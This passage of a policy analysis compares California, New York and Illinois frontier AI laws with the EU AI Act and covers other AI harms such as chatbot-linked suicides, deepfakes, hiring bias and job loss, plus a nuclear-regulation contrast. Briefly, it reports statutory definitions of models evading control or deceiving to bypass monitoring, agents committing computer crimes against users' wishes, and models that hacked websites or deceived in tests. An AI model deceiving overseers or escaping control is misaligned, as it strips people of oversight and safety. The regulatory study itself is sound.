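*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the new bill's approach "very light-touch". To satisfy opponents, legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. At least one change broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for deaths, which the committee said an earlier version had set at more than 100.

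New York's legislature had meanwhile passed the RAISE Act, which was closer to SB 1047. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing it with text taken almost word for word from SB 53. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators then negotiated some stronger measures back in. Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026.

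Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework, report on each new model, whistleblower protection | Published framework, report on each new model, registration | As in California, plus registration and a yearly audit |
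| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
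| Start | None | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |

All three enacted laws also give a developer 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The list of harms stayed the same as the text passed from California to New York and Illinois, although the deadlines became shorter, the penalties for repeat violations rose, and Illinois added audits. Pierson's account of increasing returns would predict something like this, because developers were already preparing documents around California's definition, and a state that chose a different one would have made extra work for everybody. A state can set a stricter deadline without making companies rewrite their frameworks.

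### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

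1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon.
2. It acts without meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both require a risk to meet the threshold and also follow one of the listed routes. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the threshold beside the routes as if any one of them were enough, which makes the definition look much wider than it is.

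Deaths and serious injuries are added together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. A model that caused a stock-market crash could therefore wipe out far more than $1 billion in share value without meeting the damage threshold.

The single-incident condition excludes harms that build up from many small events. Oddly, the human-oversight condition also excludes some hacking from the second route. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack that causes $2 billion in damage, the attack does not qualify because people supervised the model throughout. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on critical infrastructure.

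The definition excludes risks from information that is already available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. An early version of SB 1047 addressed the same issue with a test of whether the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which would include lawful military use, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

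The laws use the definition of catastrophic risk to decide what companies must write about, but do not forbid them to create such risks. A *large frontier developer*, one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for assessing and reducing these risks, and then follow it. It must also publish a summary of its assessments before or when it releases a new model. All developers of frontier models, including smaller ones, must report any *critical safety incident*.

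That term is somewhat wider than catastrophic risk. It covers even a single death or injury if it results from loss of control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

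### Three invented cases

Suppose a laboratory technician grows a dangerous bacterium with a frontier model's help and releases it in a railway station, making 60 people seriously ill. The definition covers this case even if nobody dies, because the model gave advice that would normally require an expert, there was a single release, and more than 50 people were seriously injured.

The case would fall outside the definition if a dozen of the 60 had only a mild fever, or if the technician could have got the same instructions from a textbook. The textbook exception would probably cause more argument, because a model may be most useful for working out why a published method keeps failing, and its developer could reply that every fact it supplied was already in print.

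The developer would have to report the attack but would not owe a penalty for the attack itself. The attorney general could seek a penalty only if the developer had failed to publish or report something, made a misleading statement, or departed from its own framework. The victims would have to sue under ordinary law, which all three statutes leave intact.

The definition would almost certainly not cover a case in which 60 people killed themselves over a year after the same chatbot encouraged them to do it. The death toll exceeds 50, but there were 60 incidents with one death in each. A lawyer could argue that the single incident was the company's release of a faulty update, but the model would still need to have caused the deaths in one of the listed ways. It did not help anyone make a weapon, and if it was talking much as its developer had trained it to, it did not evade control. Encouraging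 a suicide is a crime in California, but a separate one from murder or assault.

SB 1047 might have covered these suicides. Its provision on models acting with limited oversight applied to any crime in the state's penal code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and it did not require the harm to come from a single incident. A court would still have had to decide whether 60 deaths spread over a year were "mass casualties", a term the bill did not define.

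The current laws might require the developer to report even one of the deaths if it resulted from loss of control. But they don't define "loss of control" either, and a company would probably argue that bad advice is a different kind of failure. Legislators have addressed the risk to suicidal users more directly in separate laws on companion chatbots.

Finally, suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects a million job applicants and each loses $2,000 in wages, for a total of $2 billion. Wages from a job someone never had are probably not property. Even if a court disagreed, the rejections did not involve a weapon, a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, and the model did what the employers asked, so the definitions would not cover the case however much pay was lost. SB 1047 would have excluded it too, because its catch-all covered only harms to public safety and security. The hiring model may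 also have taken far less than 10²⁶ operations to train, in which case none of these laws would apply to it.

The definition focuses on sudden disasters, the kind for which a state might call out its emergency services. That focus, rather than severity, explains why it includes the release that killed nobody and excludes the 60 suicides.

### Who receives the reports

California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. SB 1047 and an earlier version of SB 53 would have sent them to the attorney general.

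The office must set up a way for developers and the public to report incidents. It reviews what developers send and publishes anonymised totals once a year. Large developers also send it confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. SB 53 does not let the office inspect a company, demand more information, fine anyone or delay a release. Only the attorney general can sue, and the office may pass on incident reports but does not have to.

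It makes sense to report a stolen model or a planned attack to emergency planners, but much less sense to send them reports of a pattern of smaller injuries. The attorney general's office enforces consumer protection law and negotiated the settlement with Meta over harm to teenagers, so its lawyers might read an incident report and recognise a problem outside the definition. Emergency officials have less reason to look for one. The choice of agency probably has only a modest effect, though, because the statute fixes what companies must report regardless of who receives it. Illinois avoids the problem by sending each report to its emergency agency and its attorney general at the same time.

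New York chose a financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and already requires them to report serious cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. The department's new AI office will keep a register of large developers and charge them for the cost of running the scheme. It may also write rules to carry out the Act, including further reporting requirements that promote "safety and transparency" consistent with the Act's purpose.

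An ambitious official could use that clause to ask for information about incidents short of a catastrophe. A company would reply that the Act is meant to deal with catastrophic risk, and a court might agree. Even so, New York's office has the best chance of what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, because it can make rules directly, while California relies on recommendations to the legislature (Gluck, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*).

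### How the laws provide for revision

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only to three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider whether the law still covers the right companies, but nobody has a duty to review which harms it should cover.

New York and Illinois have broader provisions. From 2028 the New York office must publish an annual report with any recommended updates to the Act, and the Illinois emergency agency must do the same from 2029. Either could recommend adding a harm or removing the single-incident condition. However, the reports these agencies read will be about catastrophic risk, so they will see little evidence of other harms unless they look for it. In each state, the legislature would have to pass any change.

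SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computation threshold by regulation, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board's seats included one each for experts in CBRN weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but none for experts in employment, civil rights or mental health. The board would have had more power than any existing body, but would probably have used it on much the same harms.

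### The European Union's route to a similar list

The EU's AI Act originally focused on product safety and fundamental rights. Legislators were still working on the text when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and they then added a chapter on general-purpose models.

The strictest duties in that chapter apply to models with *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of victims and does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

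Developers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives a reporting deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) states that the duties began on 2 August 2025, and that the AI Office could enforce them one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

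The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must treat CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as systemic risks, and must also look for others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that each company draws up its own list from broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to the well-being of society.

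Discrimination moved to a weaker tier while experts were drafting the Code. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every signatory had to address. By the third draft, in March 2025, both discrimination and privacy were on an optional list (Center for Democracy & Technology, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark*, 2025), although the AI Act itself gives harmful bias as an example of a systemic risk. In a joint letter published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), civil-society groups complained that fundamental rights now appeared only "on an informational basis".

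The final Code partly addressed this complaint by requiring signatories to consider fundamental rights when they look for risks. But a signatory can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, whereas it must always treat CBRN weapons as one.

The dispute was partly about what the Act means by a risk specific to advanced capabilities. The Center for Democracy & Technology thought the drafters read this too narrowly by requiring the capabilities to cause the risk. The *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), addressed to the EU commissioner responsible for technology, argued that once a model counts as having systemic risk, its developer must assess all such risks, including those to fundamental rights, without a further test of severity.

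The critics' reading seems closer to the Act as a whole, because the Act's definition mentions reach as well as capability, and a biased model does more damage when ten thousand employers use it than when ten do. The drafters still had a reasonable point, since a model does not generally become more biased as it becomes more capable.

Applicants rejected by a hiring model would have to rely mainly on the older part of the Act in any case. The safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, not the AI systems companies build with them. Hiring software counts as high-risk however small its underlying model, and its provider will have to check the training data for bias. The 60 suicides could come under public health, and the Act treats even one death as a serious incident if an AI system led to it.

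Europe's experience does not fit well with the claim that the first framing decides which harms the law addresses. European legislators began with product safety and fundamental rights, yet their required list of harms for frontier models is close to California's, with manipulation added. The choice to regulate models directly, which favours harms that developers can test for before release, may have mattered more than the original framing. Companies had also written most of the same harms into their own frameworks before the drafting began. But the first framing lasted in the rest of the Act, which gives rejected applicants protection that the American frontier laws do not.

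### Too few harms, or too little about them?

Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored how people actually use AI, but the objection applies equally to SB 53, which he signed. Defenders of SB 53 can answer that one law need not cover every harm, and that a short list of harms lets a state write clear duties for a few large companies. This is a good answer as long as other laws cover the remaining harms, and SB 53 leaves room for them. It overrides local rules only where they specifically concern frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk, so a California city could still regulate bias in hiring software.

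Illinois went further and gave the state exclusive power to regulate frontier models, whatever harm a local rule is meant to prevent. Chicago could probably still regulate how employers use hiring software, but it would have more trouble requiring the developer of a frontier model to test it for bias. In this way, a law that addresses only catastrophe may stop cities from acting on other harms.

People who worry mainly about catastrophe complain instead that the laws do little to prevent one. The Assembly committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state will have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce it. SB 53's special whistleblower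 protections cover only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical safety incidents, and New York's Act has no such protections.

The penalties are also small. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue, because only developers with revenue of at least $500 million count as large. Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a serious first violation would have been at least $10 million, because every model originally covered cost more than $100 million to train. Large developers in New York and Illinois must register before they operate a frontier model, a requirement that resembles licensing, but the penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

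Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, compared it to the safeguards governments built for cars and air travel, according to the Daily Herald. Regulators of cars and aircraft can order a recall or ground a fleet, but none of the three state laws lets an official stop the release of a model. The two bills that would have prohibited unreasonably dangerous releases either lost that provision or failed to become law.

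What remains works much like the FTC's early privacy cases. The state can punish a company for describing its practices falsely or for not following them. The frontier laws are stronger in one way, because they require the company to make promises on a list of subjects, including how it secures its models and responds to incidents. But a company that finds its promises too demanding can weaken them, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change.

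Audits should make it harder for developers to break their promises unnoticed. The Illinois auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, must see unredacted documents, and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework would prevent a disaster, so a developer could pass by following a poor framework.

Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, thought even SB 53 went too far and opposed it. Anthropic, labour groups and AI safety groups supported it. Americans for Responsible Innovation was considering what Congress might do. If Congress adopted SB 53 as a national standard and preempted stricter state laws, developers would no longer have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline or pay for Illinois's audits.

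## AI harms outside the catastrophic definition

The frontier laws offer very little to the family of someone who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, or to an applicant whom a hiring model wrongly rejected. These people must rely on other laws, and some critics think attention to catastrophe has held those laws back. Four harms allow a rough test of that claim: self-harm linked to chatbots, sexual deepfakes, discrimination by automated decisions, and job loss.

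### Self-harm linked to chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, alleging that its app, Character.AI, had caused the death of her 14-year-old son. The app lets people talk to invented characters. Her claims relied on product liability, negligence and Florida's law on unfair and deceptive practices. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a summary of court records by the maker of a wellbeing app, the company mainly argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims and that an app is not a product.

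Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in it, such as the alleged lack of age checks, rather than from ideas it expressed. The plaintiffs who sued social media companies relied on much the same distinction between design and content.

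No court decided whether the app had contributed to the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Garcia's case ended that October along with several others, on terms not given in the court record. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy the same month. Moen found that, as of 25 October, no court had held any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. As Dickinson would predict, general law let these families sue, but after two years it had produced no rule that other companies had to follow.

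California's legislature was quicker. Governor Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots on 13 October 2025, less than a year after Garcia sued and two weeks after he signed SB 53. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including by referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot is not human. From July 2027 companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

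Anyone injured can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. As with COPPA, the protections for minors depend on what the company knows about a user's age. In September 2026 Newsom signed a stronger law, supported by OpenAI and named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. It limits minors' time with chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher 2026).

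The federal government has mostly gathered information. The FTC (2025) sent seven companies its orders about chatbots and children under a power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. Commissioner Mark Meador cited Raine's death and called chatbots that endorse physical harm "a threat of a wholly new order", The Washington Times (2025) reported.

State attorneys general have gone further by suing under consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. They mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also complain about the collection of children's data and about chatbots that flatter users to keep them talking. The case resembles the one the states had just settled with Meta.

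The October complaints also cover AI agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes, and Iowa's complaint has a separate count on how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. State lawyers are using an old law on deception to address some of the dangers the frontier laws were written for.

### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual scene. People began posting them online in 2017, and in 2019 Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover them. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that nearly every state now has a law that covers sexual deepfakes.

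Congress took until 2025 to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-generated, without consent, and the Justice Department prosecutes offenders. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request.

The FTC enforces the removal duty. Congress treated noncompliance as a violation of an FTC rule, so the agency can seek civil penalties for a first violation, which it cannot do under section 5. Congress thus assigned a new harm to an existing regulator. But a month before the duty began, the FTC told the Senate that it was building a website for complaints and still seeking people with the skills to enforce the Act.

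The European Union targets the software that makes the images. The European Commission announced that the EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The American Act covers people who publish deepfakes and platforms that host them, so victims usually have to find an image before they can have it removed.

Political deepfakes have been much harder to regulate. More than half the states have restricted them in election campaigns, but Curl and Rozenshtein report that federal courts blocked the laws in California and Hawaii because they could deter parody and satire. The same technology produces both kinds of deepfake, and the First Amendment is the main reason regulators have made less progress on political ones.

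### Discrimination by automated decisions

American law already prohibited much of the discrimination that hiring software can cause. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies to employers' decisions however they make them. It also covers *disparate impact*, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice excludes one group disproportionately and the employer can't justify it. The law is hard to use in practice because rejected applicants seldom know that software assessed them, and even less often know how it treated other applicants.

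In May 2024, before any state had passed a frontier law, Colorado passed an AI Act that would have required companies that build or use high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the systems' effects every year. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, so the original Act never took effect. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the change to scrutiny from the federal government and from Polis.

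Colorado's new AI law applies when an automated system "materially influences" an important decision about a consumer. The law drops the earlier act's duty of care and yearly assessments but keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A rejected applicant should at least find out that software was involved, which could help in a civil-rights claim.

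Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's privacy rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan 2026, *A view from DC*). Enforcement may start slowly. Colorado's attorney general has said that his office will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants a firmer commitment, such as a delay of at least twelve months after the final rules appear (Crenshaw 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and two other consumer groups have asked for stronger rules.

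People disagree about what a fair system would do. Suppose a warehouse job involves heavy lifting, and 60 of every 100 male applicants can do it but only 30 of every 100 female applicants can. A perfect test would pick exactly those people, yet its impact ratio would be 0.5. To raise the ratio to 1, the employer would have to reject men who can do the job or hire women who can't. Curl and Rozenshtein cite at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which can't be satisfied together.

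Political decisions have weakened protection against biased software at least as much as mathematical problems have. A 1964 law still covers such software, but in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies, including those best placed to investigate it, to give disparate-impact cases a low priority. In Europe, the amendment that added the ban on nudification apps to the EU's AI Act also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring software, until at least December 2027.

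### Job loss

Legislators have done least about people who lose their jobs to AI. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has required employers to state in official notices of mass layoffs whether AI was involved, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The rule is binding, but it only requires disclosure. It also won't apply to firms that stop hiring junior staff because software does their work, since those firms lay nobody off.

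Tennessee protects performers against AI imitations of their voices, which helps singers but very few other workers. Curl and Rozenshtein thought broader legislation was unlikely soon, because many states had only recently set up groups to study the subject and nobody could predict what AI would be able to do.

Job losses are fairly easy to count, although their causes are harder to identify, so Kaminski's point about unmeasurable harms explains little here. A more basic obstacle is that American employers may generally dismiss workers they no longer need. Workers replaced by software have usually not been deceived or discriminated against, so neither the FTC nor a civil-rights agency has an obvious case to bring. Compensation or retraining would need new public money, and a limit on automation would be costly for almost every large employer. Callander's account of lobbying fits this gap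 better than it fits the other three.

### Headlines and public concern

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply, quotes the editorial's claim that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A House of Lords committee also warned that exaggerated fears of human extinction must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

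This worry includes a psychological claim, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They reported the experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

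Participants in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

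Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose by 0.18 points. In the third experiment, people in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and expected the two to matter about equally if they happened.

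One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses tested (p = 0.051 against a threshold of 0.05). The third experiment, which was larger, found a slight change in the opposite direction that could easily have been chance. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't distract people from bias or job loss, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage.

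*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the experiments that the claim that existential risk distracts from immediate harms "simply is not true". That goes too far, because people could rate all their worries higher at once, whereas an agency with ten investigators has to divide them among the harms it investigates. The public also has little say in much of this work. If a small group of specialists decides which dangers a safety institute tests for, as the theory of policy monopolies would predict, most people could care mainly about jobs without affecting what it tests. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point, that the experiments leave open questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

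Public concern still has some influence on politicians. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about AI raised more concern when they covered harms close to people's lives, such as unemployment and mental illness. They also argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long. Legislators who want to be re-elected therefore have a good reason to work on chatbots and children. Newsom signed 13 bills on protecting children online in a single day in September 2026.

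### Bills, budgets and investigators

State legislators introduced more than 1,200 bills on AI in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Only two of the frontier laws, California's and New York's, date from that year, so legislating on catastrophic risk clearly left legislatures able to pass other AI laws. But the count gives a law that sets up a study group the same weight as one that lets victims sue, so it doesn't measure how much effort or political capital legislators put into each subject.

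Federal budgets also do not suggest that most of the money went to catastrophic risks. For the 2024 financial year, Congress allowed up to $10 million for the new US AI Safety Institute, while the FTC received about $426 million and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission $455 million. Both older agencies spend most of their money on work unrelated to AI, so the comparison shows only that the institute was small. A better test would be whether the older agencies had moved staff from one kind of AI harm to another.

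The FTC could now address AI harms outside the catastrophic definition. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on safety incidents, after the companies' unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation began in the summer. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House group responsible for the government's response to such incidents.

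The FTC also handles complaints about deepfakes and studies how chatbots affect children. If its investigators spend the coming year on models that escape their tests, this other work may suffer. The investigation could also help that work, because the FTC's demands cover marketing and privacy policies, and documents about poor safeguards could support a case about vulnerable users. It is hard for outsiders to tell which is happening because the FTC's budget divides staff among broad programmes such as privacy and advertising.

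In at least one case, the FTC withdrew protection because it wanted to help the industry grow, a reason unrelated to catastrophe. When it set aside the Rytr order in December 2025, it warned that such orders risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle", as quoted in Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. A general dislike of regulation is a likelier cause of such losses than the attention paid to catastrophe, although people who lose protection may blame that attention.

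### Which harms already had an owner?

Some critics argue that the focus on catastrophe not only distracts from present harms but also suits AI developers. An essay published by Flux argues that developers sacrifice far less by warning about a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm they cause now. That was a fair suspicion about the first company frameworks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that each step of such arguments needs more evidence. For instance, investment in AI rose along with talk of extinction, but the success of ChatGPT could have caused both.

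The evidence on these four harms supports the critics less than they might expect. California passed its first chatbot law in the same session as SB 53, and OpenAI backed the second, although it deals with a present harm. Congress acted on sexual deepfakes when it had passed no law on catastrophic risk. Colorado did weaken its protection against discrimination, but under pressure from businesses and politicians who thought the Act too burdensome. There is no sign that legislators wanted to make room for work on catastrophic risk.

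The critics' argument is stronger when applied to the institutions that deal with frontier models. The drafters of Europe's code of practice demoted discrimination and the British institute dropped bias, while both kept weapons and cyberattacks. Both had short lists of harms, so adding or keeping one could mean leaving out another. A legislature that passes dozens of AI laws a year has less need to choose among harms.

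Defenders of the catastrophic focus reply that someone was already responsible for addressing other harms. This is true of discrimination, at least on paper, but the federal government has shown how easily the body responsible can stop enforcing the law. It is only partly true of harms from chatbots and deepfakes. Families could sue and prosecutors could use some state laws, but Congress and the states thought new statutes were necessary.

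The defenders' argument fails for job loss, because no regulator was responsible for it before anyone wrote a frontier framework, and none is now. But critics can't easily blame the frontier laws for this gap, because Newsom first vetoed the bill on driverless trucks in September 2023, five months before SB 1047 was introduced.

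## A contrast case: nuclear power and the widening of a regulator's duties

For years the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) said it had no authority over environmental damage from nuclear plants unless radiation caused it. In 1971 a court ordered it to weigh other environmental damage too. Court judgments and official histories cover the dispute in detail, which makes it a good case for studying how a regulator's initial view of its duties can change.

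### A mandate about radiation

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to make and test nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build and run reactors under licence, and made the AEC responsible for both promoting and regulating the new industry. In *Containing the Atom*, a history sponsored by the AEC's successor, Walker (1992) writes that the agency gave most of its attention and resources to weapons and promotion. In *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker describe the AEC's early officials as trying to protect the public without holding back the industry's growth.

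The 1954 Act referred repeatedly to the health and safety of the public but defined neither word. The AEC took them to mean protection from radiation, and its rules for licensing hearings excluded evidence about a plant's other effects on the environment.

The AEC did not even regulate every radiation hazard. Uranium mills left behind huge piles of sandy waste, called tailings, which gave off radon, a radioactive gas. The AEC controlled the piles while a mill was operating but said it had no authority over them once the mill closed. The waste usually contained too little uranium and thorium to count as nuclear material under AEC rules, and the Act did not cover naturally occurring radium. Builders in Grand Junction, Colorado, used tailings as fill under houses. Colorado banned the practice in 1966, and by 1969 state officials had found about sixty homes with radon above the level they considered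 acceptable. Congress did not give the federal regulator clear authority over old tailings until 1978.

A single committee of Congress, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, supervised the AEC and handled all legislation on atomic energy. Walker reports that the rest of Congress usually accepted its recommendations. This arrangement was close to what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly, and it gave outsiders few ways to challenge the AEC's view of its job.

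### Warm water in the Connecticut River

A nuclear plant uses steam to drive its turbines, then cools the steam with water from a river, lake or sea. In the 1960s plants usually returned this water 10 to 20 degrees Fahrenheit warmer. Nuclear plants produced 40 to 50 per cent more waste heat than coal or oil plants of similar size. Warm water can kill fish or disrupt their breeding, and it holds less oxygen.

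In March 1966 the federal Fish and Wildlife Service told the AEC that it already had authority over this *thermal pollution*, and that it should ask Congress for that authority if government lawyers disagreed. The AEC replied that its mandate covered only radiation. At a hearing that May, Representative John Dingell asked how the AEC would handle an application for a plant whose warm water was clearly going to do a river great harm. Harold Price, its director of regulation, answered that "we would be very unhappy" but that the AEC could not refuse the licence.

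The AEC also had a commercial reason for its position. Coal plants did not need a federal licence, so a rule on heat that applied only to AEC licensees would have made nuclear power less competitive. Walker reports that this is why the agency opposed bills to give it authority over heat. Its narrow reading of the Act seems to have been sincere, but it also suited an agency whose job was to promote the industry.

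The dispute reached the courts over Vermont Yankee, a plant planned for the Vermont bank of the Connecticut River. At the licensing hearing in 1967, Vermont, New Hampshire and Massachusetts tried to present evidence that the plant's warm water would encourage smelly algae and stop fish from reaching their spawning grounds, but the licensing board refused to hear it. When the company announced during the hearing that it would add cooling towers, which release much of the heat into the air, the AEC's staff checked the towers only for effects on radiological safety.

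New Hampshire sued and lost in *The State of New Hampshire v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969). The U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit admitted that the ordinary meaning of "health and safety" would cover some of the harm. But it found that Congress had been thinking only of radiation in 1946 and 1954, that the AEC had consistently confined itself to radiation, and that the Joint Committee had apparently never objected. Congress had also considered and postponed several bills to extend the agency's authority to heat. The judges saw a "serious gap" in the law's protection and said they ruled with regret, but they thought Congress should choose the agency to fill it.

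The court treated the AEC's long practice of ignoring other harms as evidence that Congress had wanted it to ignore them. This helps explain why a regulator's first view of which harms to address lasts, because an agency that reads its mandate narrowly for long enough may make that reading legally correct.

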